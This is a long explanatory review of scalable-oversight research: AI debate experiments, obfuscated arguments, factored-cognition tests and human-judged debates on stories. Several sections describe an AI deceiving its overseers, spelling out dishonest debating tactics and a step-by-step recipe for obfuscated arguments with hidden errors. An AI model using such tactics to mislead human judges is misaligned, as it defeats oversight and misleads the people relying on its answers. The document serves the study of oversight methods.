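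The weak point of such experiments is that the honest side could win just because the human liar is bad at lying. A chemist who has spent years trying to say true things about chemistry may struggle to invent a consistent falsehood, while a trained AI system may not. Irving and Askell worried mainly about this kind of mistake, where an experiment makes debate look safe when it isn't. They thought a result showing that debate failed would be easier to believe, because they expected alignment to get harder as systems improved.

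Irving and Askell had already tried a few debates among colleagues on theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who had sat in on the debate believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In the next, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, they let the judge interrupt with questions. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript picked the honest debater. They did not count either debate as real data.

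Irving and Askell wanted social scientists who knew how to design careful experiments on human reasoning and ethics, since most AI safety researchers had trained only in machine learning. They named psychology, economics, political science and law among the useful fields. Aligning a very capable system might eventually take tens of thousands of people making millions of short judgments, with many researchers to organise them. OpenAI was advertising full-time posts for social scientists when Irving and Askell announced their paper on its website.

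### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the far smaller project that followed, which four main researchers and some contractors worked on in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, and the other defended a wrong one.

The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, a design that later became common. They preferred physics partly because the judge had to deal with unfamiliar concepts, as the councillor would have to with soil mechanics. They dropped a question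 about Slinky toys because none of the debaters could explain the right answer, even though videos showed it.

At first, the debaters exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show many transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines: the judge's accuracy before reading anything, and accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, which is close to consultancy. But the workers hurried, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The results were still unreliable.

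Barnes and colleagues replaced the statistical comparison with a simpler target, which was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time in at most ten minutes. Until they met it, they would look for tricks that let the dishonest debater win and change the rules to block them.

They published no controlled results. The write-up does not give the number of debates, the share the honest side won, or the accuracy before and after any rule change. It is good evidence that certain dishonest tactics work on people, because an example is enough to show that, but it does not show how much any new rule helped. Beth Barnes told Filan (2021) on his podcast AXRP that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing.

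The table lists the main problems from the 2019 work and from its continuation in 2020.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer the debate away from weak points | Each side makes a few short claims, the debate narrows to one disputed claim, and the judge decides only that |
| Frame the problem misleadingly, using claims that are each true | Both sides present a case at the same time, and can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
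| Use a vague phrase and choose its meaning later | Cross-examination |
| Return to the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Exaggerate a probability | Scores depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The last problem arises even when both debaters are nearly right. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer, the liar wins 98 times in 100. The new scoring penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that the liar loses more points in the other two cases than it gains from the 98 small wins.

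Narrowing the debate to one claim stopped the liar from changing the subject, but it made vague language more useful to the liar. In the ice cube debate, a liar argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, more displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The liar could wait to see which step the honest debater attacked, then pick the meaning that made that step true. An honest debater limited to 250 characters often failed to explain this to someone who had just learned what displacement was.

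Cross-examination stops a dishonest debater from waiting to see which step is attacked before choosing what an ambiguous term means. The rules require saving a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which step is under attack. If it says "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step about spilling. If it gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

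Saving a copy of a model is easy, but human debaters can't be copied, so they needed a substitute. One option was for each debater to have a teammate who left the room, came back having read the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answered in the debater's place. The team had not tried this when they published the first write-up. Another option was to rewind the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, which works only if both debaters act in good faith.

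In theory, cross-examination greatly expanded the range of problems ideal debaters could settle, to include all of NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues said it also seemed to help in several practical examples.

Finding suitable judges remained difficult. By late 2020, the team was screening paid workers with two short tests. Workers qualified if they answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

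### An argument with an error nobody can find

In one 2019 debate, Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that, without friction, both had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure falls where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake, even though she knew everything her opponent knew.

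By December 2020, the problem had a name. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called it the obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a liar could build one for every physics question they had been studying. They gave a recipe:

1. Start with the wrong answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that would probably be true if your answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
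3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those statements in the same way, and keep going.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose F is false and A has a 50% chance of being true. The liar asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, since "A implies F" is false if A is true and true otherwise, but the liar doesn't know which. The liar then splits each assertion into two more in the same way, and again exactly one of the four is false. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions and still only one error, which the liar never had to hide because the liar doesn't know where it is either.

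The honest debater is in the position Bob would be in if he knew that Alice's count of primes was wrong but didn't know which half to dispute.

Suppose two AI systems are debating whether the councillor's dam is safe. One argues in 100 steps that it is. Every step looks plausible, but one is wrong. The other system is honest and knows that the dam is unsafe, perhaps because it has learned from thousands of other dams what a failing one looks like, but it cannot find the error. It has to choose one step to attack, and it chooses the flawed one 1% of the time. In the other 99%, the councillor examines a correct step and declares the dishonest system the winner. Training on her verdicts therefore teaches both systems to make such arguments.

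If the councillor rejected any long argument whenever the opponent insisted that there was an error somewhere, she would reject sound arguments along with flawed ones. Suppose the dam really is safe, and the honest system needs 100 sound steps to show it. The liar can insist just as firmly that one of them must be wrong, so the councillor hears the same exchange as she would if the argument were flawed.

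She learns little by checking steps at random. If she starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, finding one correct step raises her confidence that it is sound from 50% to 50.3%. To reach 90%, she would have to find 89 of the 100 steps correct, which is almost as much work as checking them all. Random checks do work on an argument that could fail only through many errors. If 30 of the 100 steps were wrong, checking ten would expose at least one error about 98% of the time.

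Sometimes the judge can tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a number so large that finding its factors is extremely hard, although a quick test shows that it has some. The honest debater offers the test and a proof that it works. The liar picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. A judge might still learn that nobody can be expected to find the error in the liar's argument, whereas someone should have found any error in the proof of a simple test. Barnes and Christiano therefore doubted that this example would defeat debate.

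The physics arguments offered no such clue, because honest ones were long and fragile too. One had reached about 30 statements with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. An expert may reach the right answer quickly by using concepts that took years to learn. To explain it to a layperson, she has to break each concept into many small steps, and she may never have reasoned that way herself.

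### Which assumption failed, and what came next

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the error in any argument, however long. Nobody expected to build such a debater, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a trained model could use its own shortcuts to work through arguments far too large to write out. They now thought this hope was "overly optimistic".

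Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might be too hard for any real debater to work out. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this situation on purpose, in plain English, and make it look like honest debate.

If the debaters can solve only problems in P, their debates can be trusted only for problems in MA, a class far more limited than PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a checker that can also use randomness, so a debater must be able to write down the whole proof. Irving and colleagues had compared NP to learning from human ratings, so by their analogy adding an opponent would improve little on those ratings. Barnes and Christiano thought that in practice debate might still check arguments too large for an unaided person, provided that the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training.

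Barnes and Christiano had no solution to the obfuscated arguments problem, and they believed that many important decisions rest on arguments too long and too fragile to check through debate. Researchers would have to identify a kind of argument in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without making it argue each case. Barnes and Christiano thought that theory or experiments with models would suit this work better than more debates between people. Theorists did not begin to publish protocols aimed at the problem until several years later.

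Nobody had measured how common the problem was. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors in these arguments, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The claim that the errors were so hard to find rested on a small group's experience with arguments its own members had written. Some physicists could have checked it using the existing transcripts, without a language model. The missing test is a sign of how few people were working on debate, although the project had also run into a conceptual problem.

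One reader suggested fixing the problem by having each debater write out its full argument beforehand, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported passage. The project's researchers replied that this works, and resembles how they would run debate in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Another reader thought the honest debater should switch to arguing that the opponent's case is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but said an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach gets messy, which is hard to prove to a layperson. Another objection was that most real disagreements come from clashing worldviews, in which each false belief supports the others, so opponents would never agree on which steps are valid.

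The problem also affects iterated amplification. The expert may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. This split can look just like one that leads to a correct answer, unless someone unpacks every subquestion below it.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the post in January 2021 in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*. He found the problem challenging but was unsure whether it would matter in practice, and suspected that general techniques for making models robust might deal with it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay from late December 2020, gave an argument for debate that does not rely on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small tasks for workers who each see only a part. It also proposed payoffs that are not zero-sum.

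By April 2021, Barnes had stopped working on debate. She told Filan that many of the first objections people raise seemed fixable to her, though she was not confident that debate would work overall. She also said that people can act out a debate more easily than amplification, because a debate needs two debaters and a judge. If amplification splits a question into a tree of 30 parts, it needs 30 different people, because nobody who works on one part may know the rest.

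## Tests of breaking questions into parts, 2018 to 2026

Iterated amplification works only if people can split hard thinking into small, separate tasks, a hypothesis called factored cognition. The model in training learns from an expert who had help from earlier versions of the model, so in effect it imitates a huge tree of people who each spend a short time on one small question and pass an answer up. If each person asks two subquestions, a tree 100 levels deep has 2¹⁰⁰ people at the bottom, which is more than 10³⁰.

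Each person's share of the work has to be short, because a developer can collect many examples of ten minutes of someone's work but very few of ten years of it.

Some questions seem to suit being broken into parts. If the councillor wants to know whether her dam is safe, one worker could calculate how much water seeps through a given clay at a given pressure without knowing that there is a dam. But an experienced engineer might see a crack, a damp patch downstream and an odd instrument reading, and realise that they have the same cause. Three workers who each saw only one of these might report nothing unusual. If most hard questions are like that, the tree will give no better answers than the person at the top could give alone, and X will learn nothing new from them.

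Researchers can test the hypothesis with people alone, but Barnes pointed out that a tree of 30 parts needs 30 people who know nothing about each other's work. To make such tests practical, Ought, a non-profit research lab, built a web app called Mosaic, in which each participant sees one subquestion and not the rest of the tree. To reduce the number of participants needed, Ought (2018) added "oracles", people with all the background information and no time limit. The oracles answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, and the other participants answered the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a list of what the project produced, includes two more tools for splitting questions, Patchwork and its successor Affable.

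### Programming in ten-minute turns

In one experiment, Ought ran a relay based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper. Between September and November 2018, volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematics and a short program. One puzzle is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem, the notes and the code so far, add something useful, and hand over to a player who had seen none of it. The app enforced the time limit, but Ought did not otherwise make players split the problem into parts.

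The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The volunteers worked for only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so this result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Many problems got no more time than a single programmer would have needed. Fifteen of the 40 had five players or fewer, which means at most 50 minutes of work.

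The longest chain involved 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. It failed because of a mistake in one line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. A player who spends most of their ten minutes understanding a program has little time left to find a bug in it. On another problem, the players' answer was wrong by only a hundred-millionth.

One player later recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. Turns went well when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that required no knowledge of the original problem. Most players had neither the time nor the practice to break the problem into such jobs.

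Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. It had not compared the two rigorously, and it thought players might improve once they developed strategies. It did not continue the experiment.

### Evidence from ordinary companies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, thought in 2022 that the result had been predictable. He argued that companies have long tried to split up intellectual work and have a strong financial incentive to do it well, yet anyone who has worked in one knows how badly it goes. He said that skilled coordinators are scarce and that one person's job rarely separates cleanly from another's. For example, a business owner may know what she wants from a contract and a lawyer may know contract law, but he expected them to write a worse contract together than an owner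 who was also a lawyer. He said he had seen the same problem with product designers and programmers.

Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, as on production lines and in competitive markets. But amplification has to split nearly every question, and then every subquestion, so one part that nobody can split may ruin the whole answer. A reader who had worked on laser hardware agreed. In his experience, ten engineers could design something better than any one of them could, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understood most of the project. The best solution to a problem with the laser might be in the software, and only someone who knew about both would notice.

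Wentworth also expected bad answers to spread. Suppose a worker near the bottom of the tree ignores the question and instead argues persuasively that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Each person may pass this message up to the next, whether or not it is correct. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the ones people were most likely to repeat would reach the top, even if nobody in the tree had bad intentions.

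The replies focused on how copies of a model differ from employees. Wei Dai, who often writes about alignment, pointed out that economists usually attribute inefficiency in organisations to members wanting different things, whereas copies of one model would want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked in companies of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

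Rohin Shah thought the comparison unfair for other reasons too. An organisation must train each of its 10,000 employees in a complicated way of working together, whereas a developer has to train a model only once, however many copies there are. A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers could also use methods that no real organisation is large enough to try. Wentworth wasn't persuaded by the argument about size, because organisations seem to get worse as they grow. He accepted the argument about training, but replied that if amplification depends on such training, somebody should be testing it on people now.

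Shah had predicted the relay's troubles before anyone played. For one problem that he expected to take about five hours to solve alone, he guessed that a relay would need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 players. For an easier one, he thought the fifth player might ignore the notes and solve it. Wentworth later heard a similar story from a participant. If someone who was hopeful about amplification expected the relay to fail, its failure is weak evidence against amplification. The failure does count against the idea that people will split problems well without being taught how, since Ought's volunteers had almost no practice.

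### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next published experiment enforced the split by showing each participant only one step of an argument. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) tested whether the participants could together tell if the argument's conclusion was true.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, which the expert had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false. In the largest version, a few subclaims supported the claim, and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. Another expert chose quotations to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review then rated individual steps. One judge might see only the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see a single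 subclaim with its quotations.

The method accepted a claim only if every step passed, whereas in debate the judge normally sees the whole exchange. At least four people rated each step, and Ought collected 2,722 ratings in total.

| What the judges saw | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 28 of 51 (55%) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 33 of 51 (65%) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
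| One step each of a case with subclaims | 34 of 49 (69%) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose how to combine the ratings after seeing the data. For the cases with subclaims, it took nearly the lowest rating for each step and passed the step if that rating was above 23%. Using the middle rating and a pass mark of 75% instead lowers the share of correct verdicts from 69% to 55%. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time. The choice of rule made a large difference because judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle".

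The last two rows of the table give the important comparison for factored cognition. If splitting a question into parts helps, a case in several steps should let judges reach conclusions that a few quotations could not support. Ought reported no significant difference between the two, even though some judges of the longer cases had slightly more text to read.

In one mistake, the false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The activists were adults, but in the quotations the reviewer insulted them as "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Hints throughout the review made it clear that they were adults, such as a mention that one had graduated from college, but no short quotation did. In another mistake, a reviewer was pleased that a film was spreading despite a ban in China. He was pleased because of its artistry, but the main claim was that he was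 pleased to see its political message spread. The subclaims were mostly about the film's politics, and nothing supported the step from them to the main claim. The opposing expert could not point this out, because experts could object only with quotations and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

Under one of the scoring rules, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them they had overlooked missing evidence. True claims failed for a related reason. A reviewer may spend a paragraph describing scenes that make a film sound wonderful without calling it wonderful or writing any single sentence that conveys the praise on its own.

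Ought proposed letting experts object in their own words and using larger trees, and hoped eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books. Larger trees make judges more likely to reject a true claim if one rejected step is enough to reject the whole claim. If judges correctly accept a sound step 90% of the time, they would accept a true claim with four steps 66% of the time, and one with 30 steps only 4% of the time. Larger trees would therefore need better judging of each step, or a rule that doesn't reject a claim for one failure.

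Ought listed other weaknesses. The experts worked at Ought and knew the experiment's purpose, the same person wrote each claim and the case for it, and some judges saw more than one step of the same case. Researchers could fix all of these without a language model. A stricter experiment needed more participants, an outsider to write the claims, and a scoring rule fixed in advance.

### Good parts and a bad whole

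In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that even if a tree of workers could solve hard problems, the tree as a whole might pursue goals the workers don't share. Christiano answered him point by point.

Yudkowsky imagined workers who each last one day, start out knowing arithmetic and are bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how a succession of them could invent an advanced way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. They could do it by blindly following the steps of a larger program that was doing the inventing, but then none of them would understand what the program was for, and their decency would have no influence on it. Honest clerks could carry out a fraud in the same way if none of them saw the whole scheme. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect anyone's good intentions to carry over to the system if splitting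 a problem leaves nobody who understands the answer.

Christiano replied that he was not assuming good parts always make a good whole. He thought systems go wrong because something in them is searching hard for the wrong result. He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could set up a harmful search by accident, and that amplification would then have achieved nothing. He thought they disagreed about how far people can break down intellectual work. He hoped they could find simple tasks on which they expected different results and try them, but they did not settle on one in that exchange.

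Yudkowsky's other main worry was that X would imitate a person imperfectly. A perfect imitation of a decent person would be decent, but an imperfect one could have a dangerous flaw that no human notices. He gave the example of a program meant to solve Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves them, but much harder to check that it does not also use the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals.

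Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He was counting on two other methods, one to let a smarter overseer see what a model was doing and why, and one to make models reliable even on the most unfavourable inputs. He said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. So even if factored cognition had succeeded completely, amplification would still have depended on other research.

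Richard Möhn later studied a small part of the copying problem, with funding and advice from Christiano. He asked what happens when the overseer (the expert working with copies of X) sometimes makes mistakes. In the 2018 puzzles, the program standing in for the expert never split a question badly. Christiano and Shlegeris had released their code with a warning not to expect it to run, so William Saunders, who also worked on Ought's film-review experiment, adapted it with Möhn. They got a very small version of the permutation puzzle working on an ordinary computer, and Möhn made the overseer fail at a chosen rate.

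X became more reliable than the overseer it was learning from. This is encouraging, and probably happened because scattered errors have no pattern for a model to learn. Möhn learned little else from these first runs, and said his own mistakes had made many of the results useless. He had planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, but left the field in 2020.

People tend to make the same mistakes, and X would learn them. Taking the majority answer from several copies of X would not remove these shared mistakes. If the copies err independently, a majority vote of three reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, but on a question that each copy gets wrong 60% of the time, it raises the error rate to 65%.

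### Summaries of whole books

The first large test with a language model came from OpenAI, in a paper Christiano co-wrote. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A person would have had to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it, which would have made each judgment more than 50 times as expensive. GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at once, so it could not take in a whole novel.

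A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in runs of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. At every level it also received earlier summaries so that it could follow the story. People wrote example summaries for it to imitate. They also chose the better of two attempts, and these choices trained a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. When they worked on a higher level, they read the model's summaries from the level below instead of the book. This use of the model's output to help people train it is the part of the method that comes from amplification.

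After training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them, the model could already summarize the remaining passages and combine those summaries. It produced sensible summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words, and about 5% were as good as those written by people. More often, the summaries left out important details or missed the broader context. The best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* from a version trained only by imitation mentions a woman called Laura whose cancer had spread to her bones, but not that Obama won the presidency.

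That error shows a limit of the method. Someone combining a dozen summaries can remove Laura if she seems out of place, or trace her back to the passage she came from. But they can't tell from the summaries in front of them if one lower down left out the event that explains the rest of the plot. Ought's judges had the same trouble with film reviews.

Books are also unusually easy to divide, since they come in order and every part of the work is the same kind of task, so nobody had to think of a good subquestion. Wu and colleagues themselves called it an open question how many natural tasks can be broken down. Wentworth complained in 2022 that the successes new researchers read about came from easily divided tasks with the division built in, which fairly describes the book task.

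The experiment also left out distillation, the step in which X learns to give the combined answer directly. GPT-3 learned to write each summary in the tree, but it still had to go through the tree for every new book. The researchers did repeat the training with newer versions of the model. Extra training on the lowest level seemed to improve the level above, though they did not measure this systematically.

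### Question-answering programs at Ought

Ought returned to decomposition, using language models instead of volunteers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) worked on questions about scientific papers for Elicit, Ought's research assistant. The name resembles iterated amplification, but here a programmer does the iterating.

To find out which placebo a medical trial used, the programmer might begin with two steps: finding the relevant section of the paper, then asking the model to name the placebo. The programmer runs these steps on papers with known answers and checks the record of every step for mistakes. If the model has confused two experiments in one paper, the programmer can add a step that lists the experiments and asks about each separately. The programmer repeats this process until the results are good enough or time runs out.

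On papers held back for testing, programs that split the work into more parts were more accurate than simpler programs that split it less. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research. Most of the gain came from helping the model handle long documents, so later models that read long documents well might gain less.

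This was real decomposition, designed by people for questions that somebody wanted answered. But the programmer always had the correct answers and used them to find the faulty step. The councillor would not have the correct answers about her dam. There was also no distillation, and each repetition improved the program around the model rather than the model itself.

Reppert and colleagues also cite Press and colleagues, who found that even when a language model answered every subquestion correctly, it got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Letting the model reason in writing, or write and answer its own follow-up questions, narrowed this gap. Combining answers is evidently a separate skill, and in the 2018 puzzles a program did it without error.

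At the time, Ought thought that splitting tasks into steps people could understand still had an advantage, because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. It predicted that without better tools, training on final results would eventually work better.

### The full loop

Each experiment had some of the parts of amplification.

| Experiment | Who split the question | Did a model learn to give the combined answer directly? | Did the process repeat with a better model? |
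|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 puzzles | A program | Yes | Yes |
| Ought's relay | The players, if anyone | No | No |
| Ought's film reviews | The expert who wrote the case | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed rule | No, it learned each step | Yes |
| Reppert and colleagues | A programmer with the answers | No | No, the programmer improved the program |

Only the work on puzzles included every stage of training, but a program could have computed all the answers. None of these experiments ran the full loop on questions without an answer key, with a person choosing the subquestions and a model learning to answer without them. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 also found none, though it could have missed work on recursive critique or repeated distillation published under another name.

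Recent papers on oversight still mention amplification, usually as a proposal. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists it among other methods, but the five earlier experiments it cites are all on debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes amplification in one sentence, then turns to experiments on debate and consultancy.

The idea also appears in research plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes reducing any question that is too hard to supervise to questions that people can probably supervise, and warns that people may be biased even on fairly simple ones. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) questions whether people can keep splitting tasks as these become more complex, and cites evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, can learn to split tasks instead.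 This would solve the shortage of skilled people, but it would require trusting the model's choice of subquestions despite the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Repetition also has problems. Engels analyzed chains in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. He calculated that the chance of success is below 52% when the last system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer on the Elo scale, which comes from chess.

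Some also claim that language models could improve, or are already improving, through something like amplification. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes the more cautious claim, that they could. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games against itself and learned from its own search after every 25,000 or so, for about 196 rounds before it stopped improving. A language model might do the same by thinking for a long time about a problem, learning to reach the result quickly, and then repeating this with a harder problem. The paper calls this a plausible route to much more powerful systems and perhaps to a form of recursive self-improvement.

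That claim is about ability and leaves open who checks the answers. Zelikman and colleagues had already tried a loop of this kind in 2022, in which a model wrote out its reasoning and then trained on the examples that reached the correct answer. Identifying those examples required an answer key. Yudkowsky had made the same point about Go in his exchange with Christiano. The rules of Go determine who won however many rounds a program trains for, and he could see nothing in amplification that would provide a similar check.

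## Debates judged by people, 2022 to 2026

The physics debates at OpenAI produced a list of dishonest tactics but no accuracy figures. Researchers at New York University began publishing such figures in 2022, using short stories instead of physics problems.

### Stories the judge has not read

Their questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people read a whole text before writing or checking questions about it. Other people, under a tight time limit, could answer only half of the questions. People scored 93.5% overall, and the language models of 2021 scored 55.4%. One question, reprinted in *L-Eval* (2023), is why a character called Syme accepted a mission with a man called Tate. The right answer is that he expected a reward, and the wrong options include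 that he respected Tate and that he needed a way back to Earth.

The story is invented, so a judge who hasn't read it can't work out the answer from general knowledge, which gives a debater who has read it an advantage. The debater can quote a real sentence and still mislead the judge by leaving out the page that changes its meaning.

But *L-Eval* reports that extracting paragraphs from the text is enough to solve most QuALITY questions, so a judge who sees the right paragraph may not need a debate.

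### Arguments that did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment. The researchers hired 14 freelance writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer.

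The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could scroll through the story in that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations chosen by both sides, and some saw the story, the quotations and both sides' arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong option had both fooled hurried readers and struck careful readers as the most tempting. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the other questions too, quotations improved accuracy and adding arguments did not improve it further.

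The workers leaned slightly towards whichever side had written more. Of the 91 surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because their writers never responded to each other.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested debates with a second turn, in which new writers added a counter-argument to each side. The judges were the better-performing half of 32 people who had done a pilot, and they had five minutes per judgment. They could abstain, and at first the payments made abstaining worthwhile only if they were less than 60% sure.

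| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The difference was not statistically significant, and with 16 judges the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of a few points in either direction. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were 75% sure, about 13% of judgments were wrong with or without arguments. Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help. The researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the other side. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, suited debate badly because both answers were defensible. The researchers concluded that debate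 does not help with reading comprehension, though it might with highly technical tasks.

In the same year, Bowman and colleagues ran the sandwiching experiment that went with their proposal for testing oversight. People answered time-limited QuALITY questions and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while chatting with a language model that they knew could be wrong. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. This shows that people in a hurry can get useful help from an unreliable source when they can question it, which Parrish and colleagues' judges could not do because they could only read. The result is not evidence for debate, since no opponent took part, and the researchers called the method a trivial baseline.

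### Debaters from a university team

The New York group got a positive result the following year. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people as debaters and judges for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and six belonged to the research team.

This time the judge never saw the story. Two debaters who had read it each defended one answer, writing up to 750 characters a turn. Up to 250 of those could be quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be correct. In the consultancy sessions, the single adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn.

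Judges competed on a leaderboard. Their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability they assigned to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. A judge who assigned 80% to the right answer after two extra rounds scored about −0.42. One who assigned it 50% and asked for no extra rounds scored −1, and one who was 99% sure of the wrong answer scored below −6.

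| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge was right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points (p = 0.04). If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. That calculation treats every session as independent, but some shared a story or even a question. Consultancy sessions also began in June 2023, four months after the debates, and the mix of debaters changed in between.

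The judges' scores were worse than their accuracies suggest. In three of the four conditions, the average judge would have scored higher by answering 50% right away. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 points, so most of the loss came from judges who were too confident in wrong answers. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time.

Michael and colleagues also reviewed the judges' mistakes. Judges got 25 human consultancies wrong, and in about half of them a dishonest consultant had hidden the decisive evidence. They got 24 human debates wrong. In 11, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in six the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could expose a lie. The researchers expect better debaters to leave out important evidence less often, and better consultants to hide it more successfully.

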